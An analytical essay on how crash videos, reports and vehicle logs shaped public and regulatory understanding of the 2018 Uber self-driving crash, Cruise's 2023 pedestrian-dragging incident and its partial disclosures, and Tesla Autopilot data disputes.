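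Dynamic range could explain why an unaltered recording came out so dark, but it may not be the whole explanation in Tempe. Wolf Technical Services, which later studied the lighting for Tempe police, tried to find out why the video was so underexposed and reported that "no explanation is apparent", according to Phoenix New Times' *Road Lighting Was Ideal at Site of Fatal Uber Self-Driving Crash* (2019).

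The car had a separate set of cameras for the driving software, and in the forward recording from that set, Herzberg also became visible about two seconds before impact. This match may add little evidence that the road was really that dark, because cameras tend to share the same weaknesses at night. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that cameras of this kind show a black road nine times in ten when the road is too dark to see, and six times in ten when it is well enough lit. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5 to 1 in favour of real darkness. If a second camera fails under the same conditions as the first, its black picture adds almost no further evidence.

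### What people at the scene could see

About a week after the crash, reporters from Phoenix New Times filmed the same stretch of road at the same time of night with a GoPro, and the road looked much brighter than in Uber's video. This was a good reason to doubt Uber's video, but it didn't establish which video was closer to what a person would have seen, because a camera can also make a scene look brighter than it is.

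Tests with human observers are better evidence. On the night of 22 March, Tempe police put an officer of about Herzberg's height, in similar dark clothing and holding a bicycle, at points along her likely path. Another officer drove the crashed Volvo towards the spot at 5 miles an hour and reported seeing the stand-in from 637 feet (194 metres) away. NTSB investigators watched the test and found that the street lights lit her path well enough for the operator to have detected her. They also warned that visibility at the site was "considerably greater than depicted on the video recording". The 637-foot figure probably overstates how far away the operator could have seen Herzberg, because the officer was driving slowly and knew what to look for.

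A July 2019 lighting study by Wolf Technical Services found two to three times as much light as a driver with normal vision needs to see colour and fine detail. It concluded that Vasquez could have recognised a person crossing from 1,700 feet (518 metres) away, with or without headlights. Detective Greg Bacon of the Tempe police told Phoenix New Times that "the victim would easily have been seen without headlamps." The study determined that every street lamp there was working that night, but the NTSB report, citing the police, lists one of the six as out when officers arrived.

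Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, disputed the police distances in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*. They argued that, according to the NTSB's investigators, Herzberg became visible only 3.9 seconds before impact. Because the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop, they concluded that Vasquez had just 1.8 seconds to see her and react. This subtraction understates the time available, because a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time. With 3.9 seconds left, the car was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact. Braking would have taken 22 metres, leaving a driver about 2.6 seconds to react and still stop short of her, roughly three times as long as the video suggests.

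Even 2.6 seconds is little time to react at night, when a driver has no reason to expect someone on foot. *Death By Uber 4*, by the human-factors expert Marc Green, concludes that some normal drivers would have hit the pedestrian. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or make the impact less severe, a more cautious finding than either police verdict. Moir, Tempe's police chief, had called the crash unavoidable, and three months later, in June 2018, her department's investigators called it "entirely avoidable". Moir later told Phoenix New Times that perhaps she should have worded her statement differently.

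### What the sensors detected

Street lighting affects what a human driver can see, but the Volvo also carried radar, which measures distance with radio waves, and lidar, which uses laser light. Both emit their own signal, so neither needs street lamps. "This video does not absolve Uber," the law professor Ryan Calo told The Guardian (2018) the day after the release, adding that he did not understand why the lidar had missed the pedestrian.

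Days after an Uber self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, the transport researcher Noah Goodall set out three possibilities in IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car's Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* (2018): the lidar never detected her, the system detected her but mistook her for something harmless, or it recognised her but predicted her movements wrongly. The video did not show which of these had happened, but the NTSB could tell from the car's data, which it used to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

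| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, switching several times | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; planned to steer around her |
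| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; recognised an emergency but held off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | No change | Vasquez took the steering wheel |

Uber's software tracked the woman for more than five seconds without detecting that she was crossing the road. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions, which it needed to detect her movement across the lanes. It never classified her as a pedestrian because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

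The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. When its software finally recognised an emergency, it waited one second before acting. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the delay gave the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

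Uber had set up the car so that Uber's driving software turned off Volvo's own emergency braking. Volvo later simulated the crash with that system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. These figures are probably optimistic, because Volvo had an interest in the result and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

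The record of the software's decisions came from Uber too. The NTSB checked the record's data on the car's motion against the Volvo's factory-fitted recorders, and the two agreed. But those recorders had no data on how Uber's software had classified Herzberg.

### What the clip did show

The interior camera gave better evidence, since the lighting on the road did not affect its view of Vasquez. It showed her looking down for about five seconds and then looking up, startled, just before the footage ends. The NTSB's analysis of the full recording confirmed this, finding that she looked down about six seconds before the impact and back at the road about one second before it.

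The full recording showed that the moment in the short clip was typical. Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking towards the bottom of the centre console, and she looked there 23 times in roughly the last three minutes.

The clip did not show what Vasquez was looking at. She had placed a phone at the bottom of the console, which was out of the camera's view. Records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip, and the police and the NTSB concluded that she had been watching it. Kratter and Morrison argued that the investigators had confused two phones. They said that the phone near her knee was a black-cased work phone, on which Uber required her to follow messages, and that she was only listening to the programme, which was playing on a gold-cased phone on the passenger seat. They say that the interior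 video shows her picking up the gold phone from that seat after the crash. But Vasquez had told the NTSB that the work phone was on the passenger seat, that her own phone was in her bag, and that she had been attending to the car's tablet. The tablet's data showed no interaction at that time.

These details mattered to the criminal case because someone reading required work messages is less blameworthy than someone watching television. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, a county attorney reviewing the evidence, found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. She concluded that the collision video "likely does not accurately depict the events that occurred" and asked for the expert analysis that led to the lighting study. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three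 years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported. Because of the plea, no trial jury had to decide which phone she had been looking at.

A clip of the crash's final seconds could not show some of its causes. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It also rarely checked the interior videos that would have shown operators using their phones. Green, who thinks the NTSB was wrong to single out Vasquez, argues that videos of only the final moment encourage people to blame whoever was closest to the accident. The clip is consistent with his argument, since it showed Vasquez's face up close but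 not the software or the managers.

### How footage shifts blame

People can judge the same event differently depending on how footage of it is presented. In *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent*, Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016) showed people surveillance footage of a real murder, or replays of violent contact in American football, at normal speed or in slow motion. Across four experiments with 1,610 participants, people who watched in slow motion judged the act to be more intentional. This was partly because they felt the person had had more time to act, even when they knew how much time had really passed.

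The researchers then used the responses to the murder footage to simulate juries. Slow motion roughly quadrupled the odds that all twelve jurors would begin deliberations ready to convict of first-degree murder. The effect on each juror was much smaller, but it compounds when all twelve have to agree. In four further experiments with 2,737 participants, showing people both versions reduced the bias but did not remove it.

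The position of the camera also affects how viewers judge intent. In *Body Camera Footage Leads to Lower Judgments of Intent than Dash Camera Footage*, Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019) ran eight experiments with 2,119 participants, using staged scenes and real police videos. People who watched body-camera footage of an incident judged the officer's actions less intentional than people who watched dashboard-camera footage of the same incident did. Part of the reason is that a body camera shows little of the person wearing it.

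The road view in the Uber clip resembles body-camera footage in this respect, because it shows Herzberg but not the car that hit her. The interior view does show Vasquez. It would not be surprising if this drew blame towards the two women and away from Uber, but these experiments do not establish that, because they measured judgments of intent and nobody suggested that Vasquez meant to hit anyone. Judgments of carelessness may respond differently.

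People with different backgrounds or values can also disagree about what a video shows, even when some of them find it conclusive. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the US Supreme Court considered a police chase that ended when an officer rammed a fleeing driver's car, leaving the driver paralysed. Eight of the nine justices thought that, given the video of the chase, any reasonable jury would have to find that the driver had endangered the public. For *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009), Kahan, Hoffman and Braman showed the video to 1,350 Americans. Most sided with the Court, and about three-quarters thought that the police were justified in using deadly force. But Black viewers, people on low incomes, and people with liberal or egalitarian views were more likely to side with the driver. The study compared existing groups, so it cannot show exactly which experiences or values produced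 the difference.

The Truth About Cars' *Video of the Autonomous Uber Crash Raises Scary Questions, Important Lessons* (2018) reported that, in response to the Uber clip, many people agreed with Moir that nobody could have avoided the crash, while others accused Uber of vehicular homicide.

### The case for releasing the video early

Releasing the clip before anyone had measured the lighting was useful because it let people outside the investigation check what Moir had already told the public about the videos. They could not do this while the police kept the videos private, but the release made it possible to challenge her within hours. The same evening, Kopytoff (2018), in *Video of Fatal Self-Driving Car Accident Shows Pedestrian's Final Moments*, pointed out that Herzberg seemed to be in the middle of the road when the car hit her, which did not fit the story that she had darted out. Streetsblog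 San Francisco's *Video of the Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Upends the Victim-Blaming Narrative* (2018) relied mainly on the same video to dispute the first police accounts.

Experts could also combine the clip with other information. Goodall worked out from the layout of the road that Herzberg must have crossed two turning lanes, a through lane and half of the car's own lane, about 42 feet (13 metres). That takes more than ten seconds at a normal walking pace, and even a fast runner would need more than three, so she could not have entered the road as suddenly as the clip made it look. Other specialists told the Associated Press that radar and lidar should have detected her, according to KQED's *Police Release Video Of Fatal Crash Involving Uber Self-Driving Car*. They were right, long before the NTSB published the sensor data.

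Releasing a dark and frightening clip early can leave millions of people with a lasting false impression, and some of them may later sit on a jury. In Tempe, though, the critics Phoenix New Times interviewed objected mainly to the police chief's comments. A former county attorney said she should not have made them, and a retired officer feared they would push her detectives towards a conclusion she had already announced. The police statement that came with the clip was more careful, saying that the department had not determined fault and would examine what chances the car and the driver had had to detect Herzberg.

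That statement could also have warned viewers that the camera might show less than a driver would see. The police could find this out without a laboratory, through the sight test they ran the night after the release. Waiting for complete evidence would have taken much longer. The police published their findings three months after the crash, and the NTSB adopted its report after 20 months. Until then, the public would have had little to check against the chief's account of a woman stepping out of the shadows.

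## Leaving out the decisive seconds: the Cruise crash of 2023

After a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, the driverless-taxi company Cruise showed reporters a video that, like the Uber clip, ended at about the moment of impact. This time the car's worst mistake came in the seconds after the impact.

Most of what outsiders know about the crash comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) commissioned, published and filed with a state regulator. It includes a redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

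### What the car did

At about 9:29 pm a woman crossed a downtown street against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour without braking, threw her into the Cruise car's lane and fled. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, at 18.6 miles an hour, and its front wheel ran over her.

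The car then stopped for about a twentieth of a second. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, partly because only the woman's raised leg was in view of the relevant lidar sensors. The software was designed to pull over after a side impact rather than make an emergency stop. It also failed to detect that the car was already in the outermost lane, because of an error in its map. The car dragged the woman underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 miles an hour. It stopped because dragging her made its wheels turn at different speeds, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

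Experts disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan struck her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024), uses figures from the same analysis to argue that the car could have avoided her entirely by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. There is no such disagreement about the dragging. Exponent says that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise later recalled the driving systems of 950 vehicles to correct this behaviour.

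A clip that ends at the impact looks the same whether the software then keeps the Cruise car still or drives on. The clip therefore gives no evidence about how the car behaves after hitting someone (a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1), even if it clearly shows the Nissan's part in the crash.

### Gap, omission and lie

A release has an innocent gap if it lacks a fact that the speaker doesn't know. The gap is a misleading omission if the speaker knows the fact, the fact matters to what the audience is judging, and leaving it out gives the audience a false belief. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and wants the audience to accept. The gap in Cruise's press video was innocent at first but had become a misleading omission by the next morning, although nobody had changed the video.

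Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Cruise a 14-second recording that showed both collisions but not the drag. The company made a slowed-down, 21-second version for reporters. It had a fair reason to do so, because the video corrected early coverage that blamed Cruise's car alone. The fire department's news release had described a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle and did not mention the Nissan.

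At 12:16 am, communications staff drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". Quinn Emanuel found that these staff did not yet know that the car had dragged the pedestrian. But a Cruise contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood, and a Cruise remote assistant later recalled seeing and hearing the bumps.

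At 3:45 am Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues in a company chat channel that the car had driven on after stopping. More than 100 people attended a 6 am meeting where staff discussed this, and a full video appeared in the same channel at 6:28. Senior leaders then considered correcting the public statement and decided against it. According to one person interviewed, they thought editing it would damage their credibility. An employee wrote that morning that they were leaning towards "not sharing unless we're backed into a corner".

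Cruise kept showing reporters the shortened video into the afternoon. This omission was misleading because the company knew what came next and reporters had no reason to suspect that anything did. Staff also kept saying the car had come to a "complete stop," and several news outlets repeated the claim. It could be called literally true, because the car's speed did drop to zero for a twentieth of a second. An employee who knew about the drag was lying if they thought the claim was false and misleading people with a true statement if they thought it was technically correct, but readers came away with the same false belief either way.

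On 5 October a Forbes reporter asked Cruise whether its car had dragged the woman, as a local politician had said. Cruise said it had nothing to add to its original statement. Its head of communications thought the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Even if that was right, Cruise had already chosen to share some information, and it knew that reporters were drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

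### What each audience received

Cruise chose to show government officials the full video, a 45-second recording with nine camera views and no sound. The drag was visible in one of the left-hand views. Cruise planned to play the video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. Wood presented it by video call from home, over an internet connection that kept failing.

| Audience | What it received on 3 October | What it received later |
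|---|---|---|
| Press | A 21-second video ending at about the moment of impact; the "complete stop" line | A blog post disclosing the drag, 24 October |
| Mayor's office | Full video, played twice with connection faults; no mention of the drag | Nothing further requested |
| NHTSA, the federal regulator | Partial playback at 10:30 am; the full video file at 1:40 pm; a written report at 2:37 pm that left out the drag | A second report without the drag, about 10 October; a third that included it, early November |
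| California DMV | An emailed summary without the drag; a video at 11:30 am, contents disputed | The full video file, 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides | A phone call at about 12:30 pm that left out the drag; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered the video | The full video and a written summary that mentioned the pullover but not the drag, 19 October |
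| City transport, police and fire officials | Full video at 3:30 pm without faults; officials noticed the drag and Cruise confirmed it | |

Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, called the car's second movement the "biggest issue", according to a colleague's notes. The team prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked about it, but nobody from Cruise mentioned the drag during the meeting. The video repeatedly froze or went blank, and Wood once paused it after the impact to take questions and did not restart it.

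Someone at the meeting, either Wood or a regulator, also said that the last thing anyone would want to do was move the car with a pedestrian underneath. The remark was probably about the rescue, when firefighters needed the car to stay still, but it could easily have led regulators to believe that the car had never moved with the woman under it. Some Cruise employees worried about this three weeks later.

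The written report to NHTSA left out the drag, although its instructions required "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Connection problems could not explain this omission. A paralegal who said he did not know about the drag wrote the draft, and Koopman points out that Fenrick and the communications director both approved it. The paralegal's omission was innocent, but Fenrick had discussed the drag that same morning. A writer's ignorance is therefore weak evidence that a company's omission was innocent if someone who knew more approved the statement.

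The same paralegal filed the second report, which said there were no updates. He had asked colleagues for updates on the crash and the pedestrian, and assumed that a reply about her medical condition covered both. Cruise's procedure did not require anyone to check his decision.

### Two accounts of the DMV meeting

The DMV says that the footage it saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, that Cruise disclosed no further movement, and that it learned of the drag only from another government agency. All but one of the Cruise employees at the meeting told Quinn Emanuel that Wood had shown the full video, though they differed on whether it had played to the end. The other employee shared the DMV's recollection.

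Some of the evidence supports Cruise. Wood said that the viewing history on his computer listed only the 45-second file, and he apologised to a colleague for "the bandwidth issues" just after the meeting. When Cruise showed the DMV a different, six-camera video on 13 October, an official asked where the nine-camera one was. But two of Cruise's shorter clips also had nine views, and the agenda for the 3 October meeting linked to one of them, a 12-second clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman. Cruise's own security staff examined Wood's computer and could not settle the matter.

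Quinn Emanuel judged that Cruise had probably shown, or tried to show, the full video, but that connection problems had probably kept the DMV from seeing the dragging. If so, both sides may have described the meeting honestly. Quinn Emanuel also called the dispute "beside the point", because nobody at Cruise mentioned the dragging to the DMV.

### Is it enough to offer the full video?

Eric Danko, who led Cruise's work with federal officials, defended the company's approach by arguing that NHTSA could have asked questions during the meeting or after it received the file. A complete recording also has an advantage over a company's summary, since regulators can check it themselves. NHTSA did discover the drag from the file and raised it with Cruise on 13 October.

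The meeting with city officials is further evidence for Danko's view. Wood used the same video and approach, but this time the connection worked. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and Wood played the video as many as six times. Two Cruise employees who had never seen the video also noticed the second movement, and one compared it to a "jolt of lightning". The city officials may have been unusually well prepared to notice it, though, because the fire department had freed the woman from under the car.

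This defence works only while the company can reasonably expect its audience to see what matters. Shortly after the NHTSA meeting, a Cruise lawyer who had attended it wrote that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. After the DMV meeting, Fenrick told a colleague that no regulator had really grasped that the car had moved after running the woman over. Quinn Emanuel also heard second-hand accounts of a Cruise participant saying the company was lucky the DMV hadn't asked.

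From then on, Cruise knew that the video it was relying on to inform the regulator had not done so. A duty to inform a regulator is meant to ensure that the regulator learns the fact, and Cruise could have conveyed it in one sentence, "After stopping, our car dragged her about 20 feet." Cruise did not need to know the cause first. It had prepared an answer for NHTSA that described its analysis as preliminary, and it could have volunteered that answer.

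A company that offers the full video therefore still hasn't met a duty to inform if it knows that its audience missed the key part. Sending the file can partly make up for this if the audience gets it quickly and has reason to study it. NHTSA had the file within three hours of its meeting, but the DMV waited ten days and the utilities commission sixteen. Even when the file arrives promptly, the audience has to search nine silent camera views for something the company could point out.

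Scepticism would not easily have protected the regulators. In Milgrom's persuasion game, a regulator assumes the worst about anything a company withholds, but it can only do this if it can tell that something is missing. When a company presents a video as the whole event, the video gives the regulator no sign that anything has been left out.

### The review that Cruise commissioned

Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel on 25 October, the day after the DMV suspended its permits. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It interviewed no regulators, and some witnesses were unavailable after Cruise cut its workforce by 24%.

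Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The firm found that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. It thought it implausible that Cruise would try to hide the full video from the DMV on the same day it sent it to NHTSA, and noted that Cruise had also shown the video to city officials.

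This is good evidence against a plan to conceal the recording. It is weaker evidence about the decision not to mention the drag, because an employee who hoped regulators would overlook the drag might still have sent them the file. A finding of "not established" also leaves open the possibility that some people did intend to mislead.

In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM). Quinn Emanuel's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's, even though Cruise disclosed the drag in its third report to NHTSA only after GM urged it to. The published version of Exponent's analysis redacts even the number of cameras that record the car's surroundings. Smith also argues that Quinn Emanuel's report held back in judging how Cruise dealt with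 the press. In his view, the report's details show that Cruise misled the public and at some point began doing so intentionally.

Koopman recommends assuming that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible. As an example, he cites Quinn Emanuel's statement that it had found no other "Cruise employee" who had looked at the remote-assistance data before Wood did. Readers could easily misunderstand this, because the remote assistants, who had a live view of the crash scene within seconds, were contractors.

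The review still has value despite these criticisms. It published messages that badly embarrassed the company paying for it, and Smith and Koopman both rely on its details. A biased source is more believable when it reports facts against its own interest, so the review's timeline of who knew what deserves more confidence than its conclusion about intent.

Smith holds Cruise's critics to the same standard. He says the common shorthand, "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian", is as unjustifiably incomplete as Cruise's first public statement because it leaves out the human driver who hit the woman and fled.

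### The sanctions

On 24 October the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) suspended Cruise's permit to operate its driverless service, with immediate effect. A companion order suspended its permit for driverless testing. In it, the DMV objected both to how the car had behaved and to Cruise's failure to disclose the pullover, which it said "puts the safety of the public at risk". Koopman argues that poor communication, more than the crash itself, was the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. The companion order alone does not establish this, because the DMV gave both grounds.

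In December 2023 the utilities commission ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions. The commission accused the company of withholding information for 15 days and then claiming publicly to have shared it "proactively". Fortune (2024) reported, while the case was still open, that Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million and had offered to pay $75,000.

In September 2024, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Cruise under a consent order (Chapman, 2024, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash that led*). According to the order, Cruise had also reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four of them to add necessary details about the automation's role or performance. This suggests that incomplete reporting was a wider problem at Cruise.

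Cruise paid the injured woman more than $8 million, according to a news report cited in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024).

The Justice Department's case bears most directly on intent. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and set up a safety compliance programme. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years and could resume it if Cruise broke the agreement.

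This does not flatly contradict Quinn Emanuel on the meetings. The U.S. Attorney's Office also says that Cruise tried to show NHTSA the full video but that technical problems prevented it. The charge concerned the written report, whereas Cruise, when it announced the review, said the finding on intent applied to its oral briefings. But Quinn Emanuel itself concluded more broadly that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators about the crash. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a charge that included an intent to influence the regulators' investigation. An intent to influence is not necessarily an intent to deceive, and companies sometimes accept charges to avoid a trial, but the admission is still a reason to give less weight to the review's finding on intent.

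## Vehicle logs held and interpreted by the manufacturer

Anyone who received Cruise's full video could see the dragging. The logs of a privately owned car that was using driver assistance are harder for outsiders to obtain and interpret. The manufacturer may hold the only easily accessible copy, and the entries mean little to people who don't know how the manufacturer defines them.

Most of the best documented disputes involve Tesla. Its Autopilot system combines cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla also sells a more advanced system called Full Self-Driving (FSD). Drivers have to supervise both systems.

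### What a log holds

A Tesla stores "Carlog" data on a memory card in the computer behind the central screen. After one fatal crash, investigators used this data to establish that Autopilot was on, what speed the driver had set and whether the driver was turning the wheel, according to CollisionWeek (2020). A separate Autopilot computer holds data on what the cameras detected. After a serious crash, the car can also bundle video and sensor data into a "collision snapshot" and upload it to Tesla.

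Even a simple log entry, such as whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, needs interpretation. For years, Tesla's cars detected hands by measuring the turning force on the steering wheel, and some owners fooled them by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Hands on the wheel are also a poor sign of attention. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles. In the eleven crashes with enough data, the cars had detected every driver's hands on the wheel before impact, yet no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

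Tesla itself may need time to find out what happened. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, the company said damage to the car had limited what it could recover remotely. A Tesla investigator had to travel to Florida to collect the complete logs, and the review lasted until the end of the month, according to a statement reproduced by Tech Insider.

The regulator often relies on Tesla's account too. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. For the 510 most recent, the agency relied mainly on Tesla's written narratives and had video and logs for only some of them. When it had neither video nor logs, it used Tesla's list of what data existed to decide how confident to be. The results were similar to those for the other 446 crashes, which the agency had studied in more depth, so the narratives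 were probably not badly wrong overall.

Tesla's knowledge also has gaps. Its cars need a mobile signal and a working antenna to report a crash, and Tesla mostly receives data only when a crash sets off the airbags or similar devices. Airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA found crashes that happened with Autopilot on but did not appear in Tesla's remote data.

### A true warning without its time

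On 23 March 2018 Walter Huang, 38, died when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. A week later Tesla published some of its findings from the logs. According to CleanTechnica's *Autopilot Engaged Prior To Tesla Model X Crash* (2018), Tesla said the car had given Huang several visual warnings and one audible warning to put his hands on the wheel "earlier in the drive", and had not detected his hands in the six seconds before the crash. Tesla added that he had about five seconds and 150 metres of unobstructed view.

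The phrase "earlier in the drive" could mean ten seconds or half an hour before the crash. autoevolution quoted Tesla's sentence but wrote that Huang seemed to have ignored warnings "in the seconds before the crash". TechRadar's *Tesla says Autopilot was on but ignored* made the same mistake.

In a further statement in April, Tesla tied the warnings more closely to the crash, which it said could only have happened if Huang was not paying attention, "despite the car providing multiple warnings to do so" (Fortune, 2018). Tesla added that the alerts had come several times during that day's drive, but again did not say when.

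According to the NTSB's preliminary report, as described by EEJournal, Autopilot had been on continuously for almost 19 minutes before the crash. The car gave two visual alerts and one audible alert, all more than 15 minutes before it. In the last minute, the car detected Huang's hands on the wheel three times, for a total of 34 seconds.

A hands-on alert is much stronger evidence of inattention if it came seconds before a crash than if it came many minutes earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of drivers who are about to miss a hazard have had an alert in the previous ten seconds, compared with 4% of attentive drivers. An alert in that window would then be ten times as likely for an inattentive driver as for an attentive one. For an alert more than 15 minutes earlier, the figures might be 60% and 50%, making it only 1.2 times as likely, because many attentive drivers also take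 their hands off the wheel at some point on a long drive.

Tesla's account of the last seconds covered Huang's hands and his view of the road. The NTSB also found that, about 5.9 seconds before impact, Autosteer began steering left, towards the space between two diverging lanes where the barrier stood. The car gave no alert as it approached the barrier. "What strikes me from the NTSB preliminary report is that the car was silent," said Todd Humphreys, an engineering professor, in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Tesla Autopilot System Warned Driver to Put Hands on Wheel*.

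Tesla was probably right that Huang was not paying attention. According to Marquette University Law School, he was playing a game on his phone. But the early warnings were poor evidence of that, and his inattention does not explain why the car steered towards a barrier. Tesla settled his family's lawsuit for an undisclosed sum shortly before trial.

### Why the NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation

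The NTSB had made Tesla a party to the investigation, which let Tesla's engineers help with the technical work. In return, Tesla had agreed not to release investigative information. According to the NTSB's letter to Tesla (2018), the agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, phoned Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, on 6 April about an earlier release that had broken the agreement, and Musk said that Tesla wanted to remain a party. The letter also states that Tesla issued its further statement around 10 April without consulting the NTSB, and that on 11 April Sumwalt told Musk that the agency had revoked Tesla's party status.

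Sumwalt objected that the statement was incomplete, and that it analysed the evidence and speculated about the cause. The NTSB said publicly that such releases "often lead to speculation and incorrect assumptions" about a crash's probable cause, according to the text Torque News printed. The two outlets' misreadings of Tesla's first post show how easily this can happen.

Tesla said it had withdrawn from the NTSB's investigation of a fatal Model X crash. Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, reported that the company left to pre-empt its removal and that leaving freed it to share information. Tesla also accused the NTSB of being "more concerned with press headlines than actually promoting safety", according to Fortune's timeline of the dispute (2018).

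A company facing public accusations understandably wants to respond before an investigation ends. But almost nobody outside Tesla could read the logs, so for weeks the public could not find out when the warnings had come. Tesla could have avoided this problem by including the times in its response.

### Whether Autopilot was "engaged"

People often ask whether the automation was on in a crash, but the answer can depend on how long before the impact they look. In the 16 crashes with emergency and maintenance vehicles that NHTSA analysed in 2022, Autopilot stopped controlling the vehicle less than a second before the first impact, on average. A car at 65 miles an hour travels up to 29 metres in that time. A manufacturer could truthfully say that Autopilot was off at impact, and most people would wrongly conclude that the driver had been steering.

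Futurism argued that this finding cast doubt on crash reports that seemed to clear Autopilot. The finding doesn't establish that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off so that it could deny responsibility, though some readers may suspect this. Streetsblog USA (2022) pointed out that a car may turn off some features, such as cruise control, just before a collision and leave on others, such as emergency braking. NHTSA found that emergency braking had activated in about half of these crashes. Where video was available, it also found that drivers could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds, so the late handover does not clear the drivers either.

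Tesla's safety statistics for FSD count a crash if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it, according to a June 2026 letter from US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). A crash would therefore still count if FSD switched off in the last second.

NHTSA's reporting order covers crashes in which the automation was on at any point in the preceding 30 seconds. It also covers failed attempts to switch the automation on. The table shows how the three rules apply to hypothetical crashes.

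| Rule for counting a crash | System gives up 0.8 seconds before impact | Driver cancels the steering by accident 8 seconds before | Driver takes over calmly 25 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|
| On at impact | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| On in the last 5 seconds | Counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| On in the last 30 seconds | Counted | Counted | Counted |

Real crashes resemble the one in the middle column. In 55 of the crashes that NHTSA studied in depth, the driver seemed to have turned off Autosteer without realising it, usually by nudging the wheel, while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of the 55, the crash came within five seconds of Autosteer turning off, so a five-second rule could miss up to 12. The senators add that dangerous behaviour by the automation may force a driver to take over shortly before a crash.

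A longer window also includes crashes in which the automation played no part. Of the 956 crashes NHTSA reviewed, it set aside 165 because another vehicle was at fault and 81 because Autopilot was not fully on or the crash was unrelated to it. It could not classify another 131. NHTSA can use a wide window because it investigates further, but someone who only counts the reports will overestimate how often Autopilot failed.

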